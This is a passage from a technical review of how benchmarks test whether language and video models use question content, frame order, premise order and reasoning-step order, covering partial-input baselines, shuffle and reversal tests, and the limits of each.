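The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be small. The researchers compared several ways of marking answers to mathematics problems against a program that can check them. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two markers always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Multiple-choice marking scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

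On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when the answer options were removed, and the best model tested got about 60%. The models' ranking also changed. But the drop doesn't measure how much the models had relied on giveaways, because options help in other ways. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options, so luck could account for 10 points of the drop. Options also let a model notice that its result isn't among them and try again, which is sensible and hardly a shortcut.

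Free-response scoring can't be used for every multiple-choice question. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions because they made no sense without their options or had several correct answers. The remaining set was skewed towards science and mathematics. The method also does not help against memorisation, since a model that has memorised an answer can produce it without the options.

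### What a partial-input score can establish

When a model scores well without the question, at least some of the items don't require the question. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the model ignores the question when it has it. A small invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the longer option is right in 80 of them. Two models both fall back on length when they don't get the question, so both score 80%. With the question, both score 90%:

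- Model A uses the question and answers 90% correctly, whichever option is longer.
- Model B leans towards the longer option. It is always right when that option is correct and right half the time when it isn't, which gives 80 + 10 = 90.

If we keep the options but replace each question with one that makes the other option correct, the longer option is right in only 20 cases.

| | Options only | Question and options | Same options, new questions |
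|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 60% |

The first two columns are identical, so no amount of comparing them can tell the models apart.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Srikanth and Rudinger ran the kind of test in the third column, editing examples to change the premise but keep the hypothesis. On the SNLI part, their model got 76–90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the edit turned a hypothesis that might be true into one that had to be true. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score is a reason to check whether a model uses the rest of the input, but doesn't show whether it does.

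Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran a similar check on multiple-choice questions. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but had different answers. A model that ignored the question could do no better than chance on the resulting 820 questions. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on the original datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. So no model's rank depended mainly on using the options alone. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if all twelve had relied on the options to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence that the ranking is sound than that the models don't use this shortcut.

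A low partial-input score can mislead too. Suppose a reading test has 100 items, 25 in each cell of this table, and every story describes how the person it names won a race:

| | "Did Anna win?" | "Did Ben win?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Story about Anna** | Yes | No |
| **Story about Ben** | No | Yes |

A model can get every item right by checking whether the name in the question also appears in the story, without using anything the story says about the race. Testing a model on only the story or only the question won't reveal this shortcut, because it requires both. In either case the model will score 50%, which is chance.

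Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". With that word, the model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions usually smile at cameras. This shortcut doesn't require either sentence to be complete, but a baseline that hides the whole premise can't reveal it.

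The baseline may also be too weak, as video researchers found when they gave models an arbitrary frame instead of letting the atemporal probe choose one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 23% when they only prompted it. They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected partly to lower choices-only scores. Prompted models do score lower on it, but the trained model scored 93%, higher than its 87% on HellaSwag. Training reveals cues in the options, including some that an ordinary model may never have learned to use.

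A high score from only part of the problem counts more against a benchmark when the visible part couldn't contain legitimate evidence, as is clearly the case in some newer tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks that give a model the record of a failed run by an AI agent and ask which step caused the failure. On some of these benchmarks, a rule that always names the last step, regardless of what the record contains, is almost always right. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, the official answer was set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up. On the confirmed cases alone, the accuracy of rules based on position fell to near chance.

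The baseline revealed a fault in that answer key, but not whether a model judging the runs also relied on position. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests this by editing a record to move one cue while leaving the error in place. If the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused it.

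## Shuffling and reversing video frames

Cutting a video down to one frame removes both the order of events and most of the images. A shuffle test removes only the order. The experimenter gives the model all the frames in random order and compares its score with its score on the original video.

### Actions that people can't recognize out of order

In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) used shuffling to find out which actions in Kinetics and Something-Something depend on time. They tested people on the shuffled clips instead of picking out the actions where a network's accuracy fell, because nobody knew how well networks could represent time, and a definition based on one network would have reflected that network's weaknesses.

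Shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and the human visual system tends to join successive frames into movements that never happened. To prevent this, the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, keeping the other half black. The result looked like a slide show, with no apparent motion.

In the version published in 2021, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues report using 20 annotators and 15 to 30 videos per class. Nobody can keep 400 class names in mind, so the annotators chose from 5 to 15 similar actions. A clip of barbecuing, for example, came with other kinds of cooking. A class counted as temporal if it met two conditions:

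1. The annotators' accuracy was above 70% with the frames in order, which showed that the class name was clear enough.
2. Their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on Kinetics, or 60 on Something-Something, when the frames were shuffled.

The researchers also added classes that people often confused with these, since "opening" is only hard to recognize if "closing" is among the options. They ended up with 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes. Something-Something's low count is more surprising, because its designers had tried to stop objects from revealing the action. Both counts depend on thresholds the researchers set separately for each dataset, so they don't reflect a natural division between classes.

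Shuffling the frames lowered people's accuracy by 73 points on ski jumping, which they confused with other kinds of skiing, and by 47 points on sneezing, partly because they took sneezes for yawns. Yawning is on the researchers' list of 50 static classes, where shuffling made little difference. This may be an artefact of scoring each class separately, since someone who calls every shuffled sneeze a yawn will still get the yawns right. One Something-Something class, lifting one end of an object and letting it drop, is on both lists, so the individual labels are best treated as approximate.

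The two lists were still useful for testing networks. Of eight network versions, I3D with ordinary frames had the highest overall accuracy but the second-smallest advantage on temporal classes over static ones. In another experiment, shuffling frames reduced accuracy much more for a network trained on temporal classes than for one trained on static classes. Whether a network uses frame order therefore depends partly on whether doing so helped it during training.

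### Shuffled frames and current models

Human tests are slow, so later researchers went back to using models. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, built VBenchComp, a procedure that sorts a benchmark's questions according to how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer them:

1. If both models are right without the video, the question is answerable from text.
2. If both are right with the frames in order and after each of two random shuffles, the question is robust to shuffling.
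3. If at least one model is right with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling, the question is order-dependent.
4. All remaining questions go into a group called "others".

| Share of questions (%) | Answerable from text | Robust to shuffling | Order-dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |
| EgoSchema | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| Video-MME | 31.2 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
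| LVBench | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |

NExT-QA, built to test causes and time order, has the smallest share of order-dependent questions among the seven benchmarks in the study. But the study counts a question as robust only if two models are right every time, and as order-dependent if even one model changes its answer. If both models guessed at random each time on a four-option question, it would be counted as order-dependent in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The rules can also miss questions that do need order, because those too hard for both models may end up in "others".

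Results are also harder to interpret when few questions depend on frame order. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B overall but scored 37.8% on the order-dependent questions, compared with 46.7% for LLaVA-Video. Feng, Lai and colleagues read this as a sign that Qwen2-VL has a weaker grasp of time, but there were only 45 such questions, so the two models differed by four answers.

*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the frames of nine benchmarks and found that two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, kept over 82% of their original accuracy. Song and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in their audit of video benchmarks. This ratio is easy to misread because it ignores chance, so a model that guesses every answer keeps 100%. On TVBench, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision scored 45.3% with the frames in order and kept 83.7% of that score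 after shuffling, or about 37.9%. Chance is 33.3%, so the model lost more than 60% of its accuracy above chance. On EgoSchema, by contrast, it kept 99.4% of a score of 60.1%, where chance is 20%, so frame order contributed almost nothing.

Some newer models lose a noticeable part of their score when frames are shuffled. *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events, reports that shuffling lowered a Qwen 3.6 model's accuracy by 7.9 points from 27.3%, a loss of more than a quarter. The model did no worse on questions about whether an event was visible, but worse at counting and describing events.

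Another experiment by Ahn and colleagues suggests that a model can answer from its knowledge of how events usually unfold instead of from the order of the frames. They rearranged whole events in instructional videos and asked three commercial models to list the events in the order shown. One video showed someone laying out stones and pine needles, lighting the needles and looking at the ashes. GPT-4o listed these events correctly, but gave the same order when the video was rearranged to show the ashes first. On one set of such videos, its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 2.1% after the rearrangement. In 80% of the cases where its answer went from right to wrong, it had given exactly the same order both times.

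When the researchers joined four unrelated clips together, so that no familiar story suggested an answer, GPT-4o listed all four correctly in 80% of the videos, compared with 85% for people. These videos were easier in some other ways, with abrupt cuts between events and a fixed list of actions to choose from. Even so, GPT-4o evidently had some ability to follow order that it did not use on the instructional videos.

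### Order-gain and multi-frame gain

Shuffling and single-frame tests measure different things, and two simple quantities keep them apart:

$$\text{order-gain} = \text{accuracy(ordered frames)} - \text{accuracy(shuffled frames)}$$

$$\text{multi-frame gain} = \text{accuracy(full video)} - \text{accuracy(one frame)}$$

In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) calculated both for two families of open models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips with five kinds of question. The figures are averages within each family, in percentage points.

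| Question about | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order-gain, Molmo2 | Order-gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

On speed, the models gained 11 points from having the whole video but very little from having it in order. This makes sense if the frames are evenly spaced in time, because a fast ball's positions are then further apart than a slow ball's, whatever order the frames are in. A reader who saw only the multi-frame gain could easily mistake those 11 points for evidence that the models understand how events unfold.

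The questions about the order of events show a different problem. Their order-gain is larger than their multi-frame gain, so the models did worse with all the frames shuffled than with just one. Rahman attributes this to the single-frame test repeating the first frame of the clip, which gives away what happened first.

Many models receive written timestamps with video frames. If the timestamps move with the frames in a shuffle test, a model could in principle use them to restore the original order. In the basic shuffle condition, Rahman therefore moved only the pictures and left the timestamps in place. This prevents a model from using the timestamps to undo the shuffle, but it also gives each picture a false time, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the mismatch.

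### Playing the video backwards

Shuffling a clip's frames produces something unlike normal footage, whereas reversing them keeps movement smooth and neighbouring frames together. Reversal can also change the correct answer in a known way. For example, a door that opened in the original clip closes in the reversed one. An experimenter can then check whether the model gives the new answer, which is much more informative than a fall in accuracy.

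Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, ran LLaVA-OneVision 7B on eight benchmarks with the frames in order, shuffled and reversed, and often found little or no difference. To detect smaller effects, they compared the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ with the original clip and $\tilde{p}_k$ is its probability with the reversed clip, their temporal divergence score is

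$$\text{TDS} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\tilde{p}_k}$$

The score is zero if reversing the frames doesn't change the model's answer probabilities, and it can rise even when the model's top answer stays the same. The average score across three models was high for TVBench and TempCompass and low for NExT-QA.

They also asked models whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. Nearly all the open models gave the same answer to every clip, so they scored 50.0% on one set of videos and 51.6% on another. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%.

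Models also tend to describe reversed events as if they were running forwards. Rahman gave seven models 95 reversed clips without indicating that they were reversed. For six of the models, 59–75% of the wrong answers would have been right for the original clip, compared with about 37% expected if the errors were random. When shown construction footage that looked like a demolition in reverse, the models answered that the building was "being constructed". In a separate experiment, Rahman reversed the frames but not the model's internal record of their positions, to find out which of the two a model relies on.

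### When the score doesn't change

If a model scores 85% on both ordered and shuffled frames, most of the questions don't require order, because the model answered them without it. We still don't know whether the model could use order if it had to. If it scores 35% on both, where chance is 25%, we also don't know whether the questions require order. They may be hard for some other reason, or they may depend entirely on order and the model can't use it. The temporal divergence score has the same weakness, since it relies on models whose ability to use frame order is in doubt.

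An unchanged average can also hide changes that cancel out, as *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out. In that study, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. But one test set had only 105 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Testing people on the same clips helps to show whether the questions are at fault. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) used three-second clips that ten people had judged as forwards or backwards in an earlier experiment. It left out clips of repetitive movements, which people judged poorly because they look much the same in both directions. On the remaining 212 clips and their reversed versions, people scored 89.2%, GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% and GPT-5 scored 56.1%. The selection favoured people, because it kept clips on which they had agreed,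 but they had scored 77.6% even before it.

Matta and colleagues also ruled out too few frames and too little reasoning as explanations for the models' poor scores. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% when it received all 30 frames per second, hardly better than with four. GPT-5 did no better at high reasoning effort than at low, and answered "forwards" even more often. People had this bias too. In the earlier experiment, they misjudged 39% of reversed clips and only 9% of normal ones.

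A human control shows the information is in the video, but people might be using details the model never receives, such as frames it doesn't sample. A second model that succeeds on similar input removes this doubt. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a video model that scored 98.1% on the same benchmark, well above people, using 16 small frames per clip. They trained it to recognize playback direction on clips from Something-Something, and the test clips came from another dataset, so a quirk of the training videos is unlikely to explain the result.

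Han and colleagues also found that ordinary models can lose the information after the vision encoder has captured it. A simple classifier using features from InternVideo2's vision encoder could tell the direction 81.1% of the time, but the complete video model scored 50.0%, even after training on the task. The problem lay largely in the component that converts the encoder's output into tokens for the language model. When they replaced it with one that kept all 16 time steps separate, accuracy rose to as much as 95.1%.

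The second model has to score higher than the first on ordered video, not just lose more accuracy when the frames are shuffled. A larger loss could just be a reaction to unfamiliar input, as with the frozen clips in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Even a higher score on ordered video doesn't always show that a model makes better use of frame order. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling clips of facial expressions hardly affected the accuracy of general vision-language models, and that specialist video classifiers were more accurate. But the classifiers had been trained on labelled clips of the same kind, so they may just have been better at recognizing expressions from a single frame.

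Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, created the second model by training the first. Their training clips include pairs such as a ball speeding up and the same clip in reverse, where the ball slows down. Both clips contain the same frames, so only their order can reveal the answer. If $M$ is the collection of frames without their order, $q$ is the question, and $c$ and $c'$ are two possible answers, their condition for needing order is

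$$P(M \mid q, c) = P(M \mid q, c')$$

When this holds, a model that doesn't know the frame order can do no better than always choosing the more common of the two answers.

The researchers trained three open models on 4,000 synthetic clips, most built around this principle. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of real and synthetic motion rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames changed average accuracy by less than one point, so the improvement did not come from seeing more clips or learning the answer format. The largest gains, of 14 to 22 points, were on TOMATO, one of the four. The trained models lost their advantage when the researchers shuffled or reversed the test frames. The questions were the same before and after training, so frame order was already useful for answering them, and the original models had underused it.

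## Shuffling premises and reasoning steps

When an experimenter shuffles the frames of a door clip, the only evidence of whether the door is opening or closing disappears, so a model that relied on it should do worse. Many text problems work the other way round. The order of the premises in a logic puzzle usually carries no information, and a competent model should give the same answer whatever the order. Here is a puzzle with five premises:

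1. The alarm is on.
2. If the alarm is on, the door is locked.
3. If the door is locked, the courier leaves.
4. If the courier leaves, the parcel goes to the depot.
5. If the parcel goes to the depot, Maria collects it tomorrow.

The premises imply that Maria collects the parcel tomorrow whichever of the 120 possible orders they appear in, but some orders take more work. Someone who reads from top to bottom, applying each rule once its condition is met, needs one pass through the list above and five passes through the same list reversed. A model that could make only one such pass would reach the answer in 1 of the 120 orders.

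| What the experimenter does | What a competent model should do |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the frames of the door clip | Do no better than guessing |
| Reverses the door clip | Give the opposite answer |
| Reorders the five premises | Give the same answer |

An order-gain of zero is the ideal result on the puzzle, although it would be a poor one on the door clips. But a model that answers "yes" to everything would also score zero, so a test of reasoning also needs edits that should change the answer. For example, if premise 3 said that the courier waits, the conclusion about Maria would no longer follow.

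The order of words in a sentence is more like the order of frames, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but mean different things. *Out of Order* (2020) examined how much word order matters in standard tests of language understanding. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later studies as finding that word order has little impact. As with video, this is a warning about the tests or the models.

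### Reordering the premises

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) used generated puzzles like the one about the parcel, written with nonsense words, as in "If fum, then wozz". The conclusion always followed from the premises, so a model could have scored 100% by always agreeing that it did. To prevent this, the paper gave credit only if every step of the model's written proof was valid.

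They measured how closely each list of rules followed the order of the proof with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of rules in proof order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of rules}}$$

It is 1 when the rules are in the order of the proof, −1 when they are in reverse, and about 0 for a typical random order. These are the results for proofs that needed 12 rules:

| Valid proofs (%) | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
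|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them. Their most common error was inventing facts, which Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to apply rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, a model would often make up whatever was missing. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its proofs when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were reversed. GPT-4-turbo did better with the reversed list than with a partly shuffled one, which would make sense if it sometimes worked backwards from the conclusion.

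The researchers also rearranged the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These losses probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the researchers found some of the new orders by trying one after another until a model failed.

Reordering could also make a problem harder for people. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, and a model subtracted them at the end and answered 290. A reader of that version has to work out when each event happened as well as do the arithmetic.

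### Premise order and newer models

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) described queues of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. The original statements were already in random order, so the test compared one random order with another and doesn't show that order has stopped mattering. Averaged over many problems, even a model that is very sensitive to order should score about the same on both.

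Comparing the two answers to each problem is more informative than comparing overall scores. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original problems and 72.0% on versions that Jiang and Zhai had reshuffled and partly reworded, using phrases such as "Bob is behind Amy". Yet it got one version right and the other wrong in 32.9% of the pairs. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the model's randomly sampled answers could vary even between identical prompts.

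Reasoning before answering removed most of the inconsistency. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and in 99.4% at high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people in the queue, it scored 94.0% on the original problems at high effort but 65.0% on the altered versions. Those versions were reworded differently from the ones in the first test, so the length of the queue may not be the only cause of the lower score.

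Even the near-perfect scores don't show that GPT-5.4 worked out the order of the whole queue. Every question was about the people at the two ends, so a single statement was enough to answer it. For example, if Amy is at one end and is in front of anybody, she must be first.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) found clearer order effects in open reasoning models in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They gave the models long lists of constraints of the form "either A or B" and asked whether all of them could be true together. Shuffling the constraints made a statistically significant difference in all four families of problems. It helped in one family, where the original order had grouped linked constraints together. The researchers suspect that these groups led models to settle on a wrong structure too early. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based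 Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the arguments in a prompt also improved GPT-4o's results but worsened those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model that is sensitive to premise order may still be reasoning, but unreliably. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that people also draw different conclusions when the same premises are reordered. In that study, reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models tested.

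A model can give consistent answers without ignoring the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models shuffled lists of function values, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Models that solved more of these problems tended to distinguish more clearly between the different orders in their internal representations. The rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.86 in three versions of the task, although the lowest figure was inconclusive once Tao allowed for model size. Perhaps a model has to keep track of where each function value is in the list to look it up.

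A model can also give stable answers by using a shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to solve arithmetic problems without a chain of thought. When the lines of each problem followed the order of the calculation, the model learned to work through them step by step and got 99% right on problems one step longer than any in its training. When the lines came in random order, it learned to combine the numbers directly.

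That shortcut works for a = 1 + 2, b = a + 5, c = b + 4, because 1 + 2 + 5 + 4 gives the correct 12 in any order. It fails when a variable is subtracted, as in b = 5 − a. If a test contained only additions, a model could therefore give the correct answer in every order without working out how the lines depend on one another.

### Shuffling a finished chain of thought

The steps in a chain of thought build on one another, so their order might be expected to matter more than the order of premises. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested this in May 2026 with three open models, in three stages:

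1. Each model solved problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, CodeElo, a set of competitive programming tasks, and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers saved its chains of thought.
2. They shuffled the tokens, the words or the lines of each chain.
3. They gave the same model the question and the shuffled chain, followed by words such as "Thus, the answer is", so that it had to answer at once.

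The researchers made the models answer immediately because a model that can write freely may just solve the problem again. When given no chain but allowed to write freely, OLMo scored 28.3% on AIME and DeepSeek scored 46.3%. Both scored 0% when they had to answer immediately. The table gives the results for immediate answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No chain |
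|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025:** OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| **CodeElo:** OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| **GPQA-Diamond:** OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
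| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |

On AIME, shuffling the lines made almost no difference, and two of the models did about as well even with all the words jumbled. According to the paper's summary, line shuffling lowers scores by less than half a point across all the models and subjects, but this is inconsistent with its figures for code. On CodeElo, OLMo lost 9.6 points, GPT-OSS 6.9 and DeepSeek 2.5. A version of OLMo with only the general pretraining lost 15.3.

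Shuffling probably hurts performance more on code than on AIME because a program depends on the order of its lines. If the chain contains a draft of the program, shuffling puts those lines out of order. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so it fits on one line and stays intact.

The main weakness of the experiment is that a finished chain usually contains the answer. One sample chain in the paper, for a problem whose answer is 70, contains that answer seven times, mostly in short lines such as "Thus answer 70". Shuffling leaves those lines intact, so the model only has to find the answer. The test therefore measures how well a model extracts an answer that it has already derived with the steps in their normal order. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only extraction.

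They also hid the answer wherever it appeared in the AIME chains. GPT-OSS then scored 73.3% with the lines in order and 71.3% with the lines shuffled. This is better evidence that the model can use a chain as a loose collection of facts, but the last calculation may still reveal the answer. In the sample chain, the model would still have "21+49 =" and would only need to add two numbers. When the researchers masked all the letters as well, order mattered much more, and the model scored 68.1% with the lines in order and 51.8% with them shuffled. Without the words, a number's position may be one of the few clues to its purpose.

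### Training on shuffled steps

Order matters more when a model is learning to write a chain of thought. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains that another model had written. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.2% to 66.3%. When they shuffled two thirds of the steps in the training chains, the trained model scored 57.2%. When they shuffled all the steps, it scored 56.1%, about 2 points higher than before training.

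The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of phrases typical of reasoning, but it used them in the wrong places. More than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to earlier calculations it had never made.

This is compatible with the results for finished chains. A model given a complete chain has access to all the intermediate results, whatever their order, while a model writing one can build only on what it has written so far.

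Some of Li and colleagues' results support their paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Training on chains that ended in wrong answers still gave a score of 63.1%, and training on chains with 70% of the digits replaced at random gave 62.0%. But the score fell to 2.7% when all the digits were replaced, so content clearly matters too.

He, He and colleagues got a different result. They recorded which earlier steps each step relied on, and only used new orders that kept each step after those it needed. Adding these reordered solutions to the training data raised average accuracy on three logic benchmarks by about 2 to 3 points for each of three small models. The extra examples may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that changing the order is harmless in itself, and that the damage in Li and colleagues' experiment came from separating steps from what they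 relied on.

### A closer counterpart to frame shuffling

A line such as "b + 7 divides 56" means the same thing wherever it appears in a chain of reasoning, so a good reader could often reconstruct a shuffled argument. A single video frame of a half-open door, however, doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. A text version of the frame shuffle therefore needs lines whose order determines the answer.

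Instructions work well for shuffling because changing their order can change the answer. Suppose a ball is under cup 1, and the text says to swap the contents of cups 1 and 2, then those of cups 2 and 3. The ball ends up under cup 3. If the instructions are reversed, it ends up under cup 2. A short program can generate many such problems and compute the answer for every order, so an experimenter can check whether a model gives the new answer after a shuffle. A model that ignored order would give the same answer to both versions. Luan and colleagues used this principle to make training clips for video models.

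For chains of thought, a finer measure than accuracy would help. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffle the lines of a chain $s$ several times and measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the question and the chain, and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are the shuffled chains. When Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers whose chains had a high $F$, it scored 46.8% on five kinds of puzzle that were not in its training. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 41.8%, a difference of 25 problems out of 500.

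A high $F$ could still be a reaction to unfamiliar text, like C3D's reaction to frozen clips. An experimenter could check this by comparing shuffles that keep every step after the steps it relies on, as He, He and colleagues did, with shuffles that don't. If only the second kind made the answer less probable, unfamiliarity would be a less likely explanation. The experimenter would also have to cut off each chain before the answer, or a calculation that gives it away, first appears.

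## Matched video clips that differ only in what happens over time

A test of whether a model uses time order needs items whose answers change when the order of events changes. Early video datasets, collected from YouTube, contained few such items. To separate an action from its usual surroundings, researchers have to film, edit or simulate clips and write wrong answers that also fit the scene.

### Objects that don't give the answer away

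For Something-Something, a 2017 dataset, crowd workers received short templates such as "Opening [something]" and filmed the action with objects of their own choice. A worker might open a drawer, a jar or an umbrella, so recognizing the object reveals little about the label. Many templates also have an opposite, such as "Closing [something]", which workers could film with the same objects. But workers filmed each clip separately, so two clips with opposite labels can still differ in many other ways. Objects also rule out some actions even when the label doesn't name them. A brick, for example, can't be poured. This may partly explain why Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found so few temporal actions in the dataset.

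CLEVRER (2020) gives its designers more control because a computer simulates every clip. Cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a plain surface and collide. Some questions are about what happened, and others are about what would have happened without one of the objects. The designers could answer the second kind by deleting the object and rerunning the simulation. CausalVQA, which Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* describes as a set of questions about cause and effect in real-world scenes, also includes counterfactual questions. Real footage can't be rerun with an object removed, so their official answers have to rest on human judgement.

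Counterfactual questions and counterfactual clips test different abilities. Suppose a clip shows a red ball knocking a blue cube into a green one. An experimenter could ask the counterfactual question of whether the cubes would have touched without the ball, and the model would have to predict events it isn't shown. Or the experimenter could add a counterfactual clip in which the ball misses, and ask whether the cubes touch in each clip. The model would then only have to report what happened, and its answers for the two clips should differ.

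A wrong answer to the counterfactual question is harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the physics or failed to follow the original collision. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) covers CRAFT, a two-dimensional relative of CLEVRER that also has counterfactual questions. Early models did badly on it mostly because they failed to recognize events and interactions in the videos. A right answer can be misleading too. If the ball stays in a far corner, a single frame may be enough to guess that removing it would change nothing.

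### Repairing MVBench

MVBench is a widely used benchmark for video language models, with 20 tasks meant to require an understanding of time. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o scored 47.8% on it with one random frame and 49.1% with the video. Chance is 27.3%.

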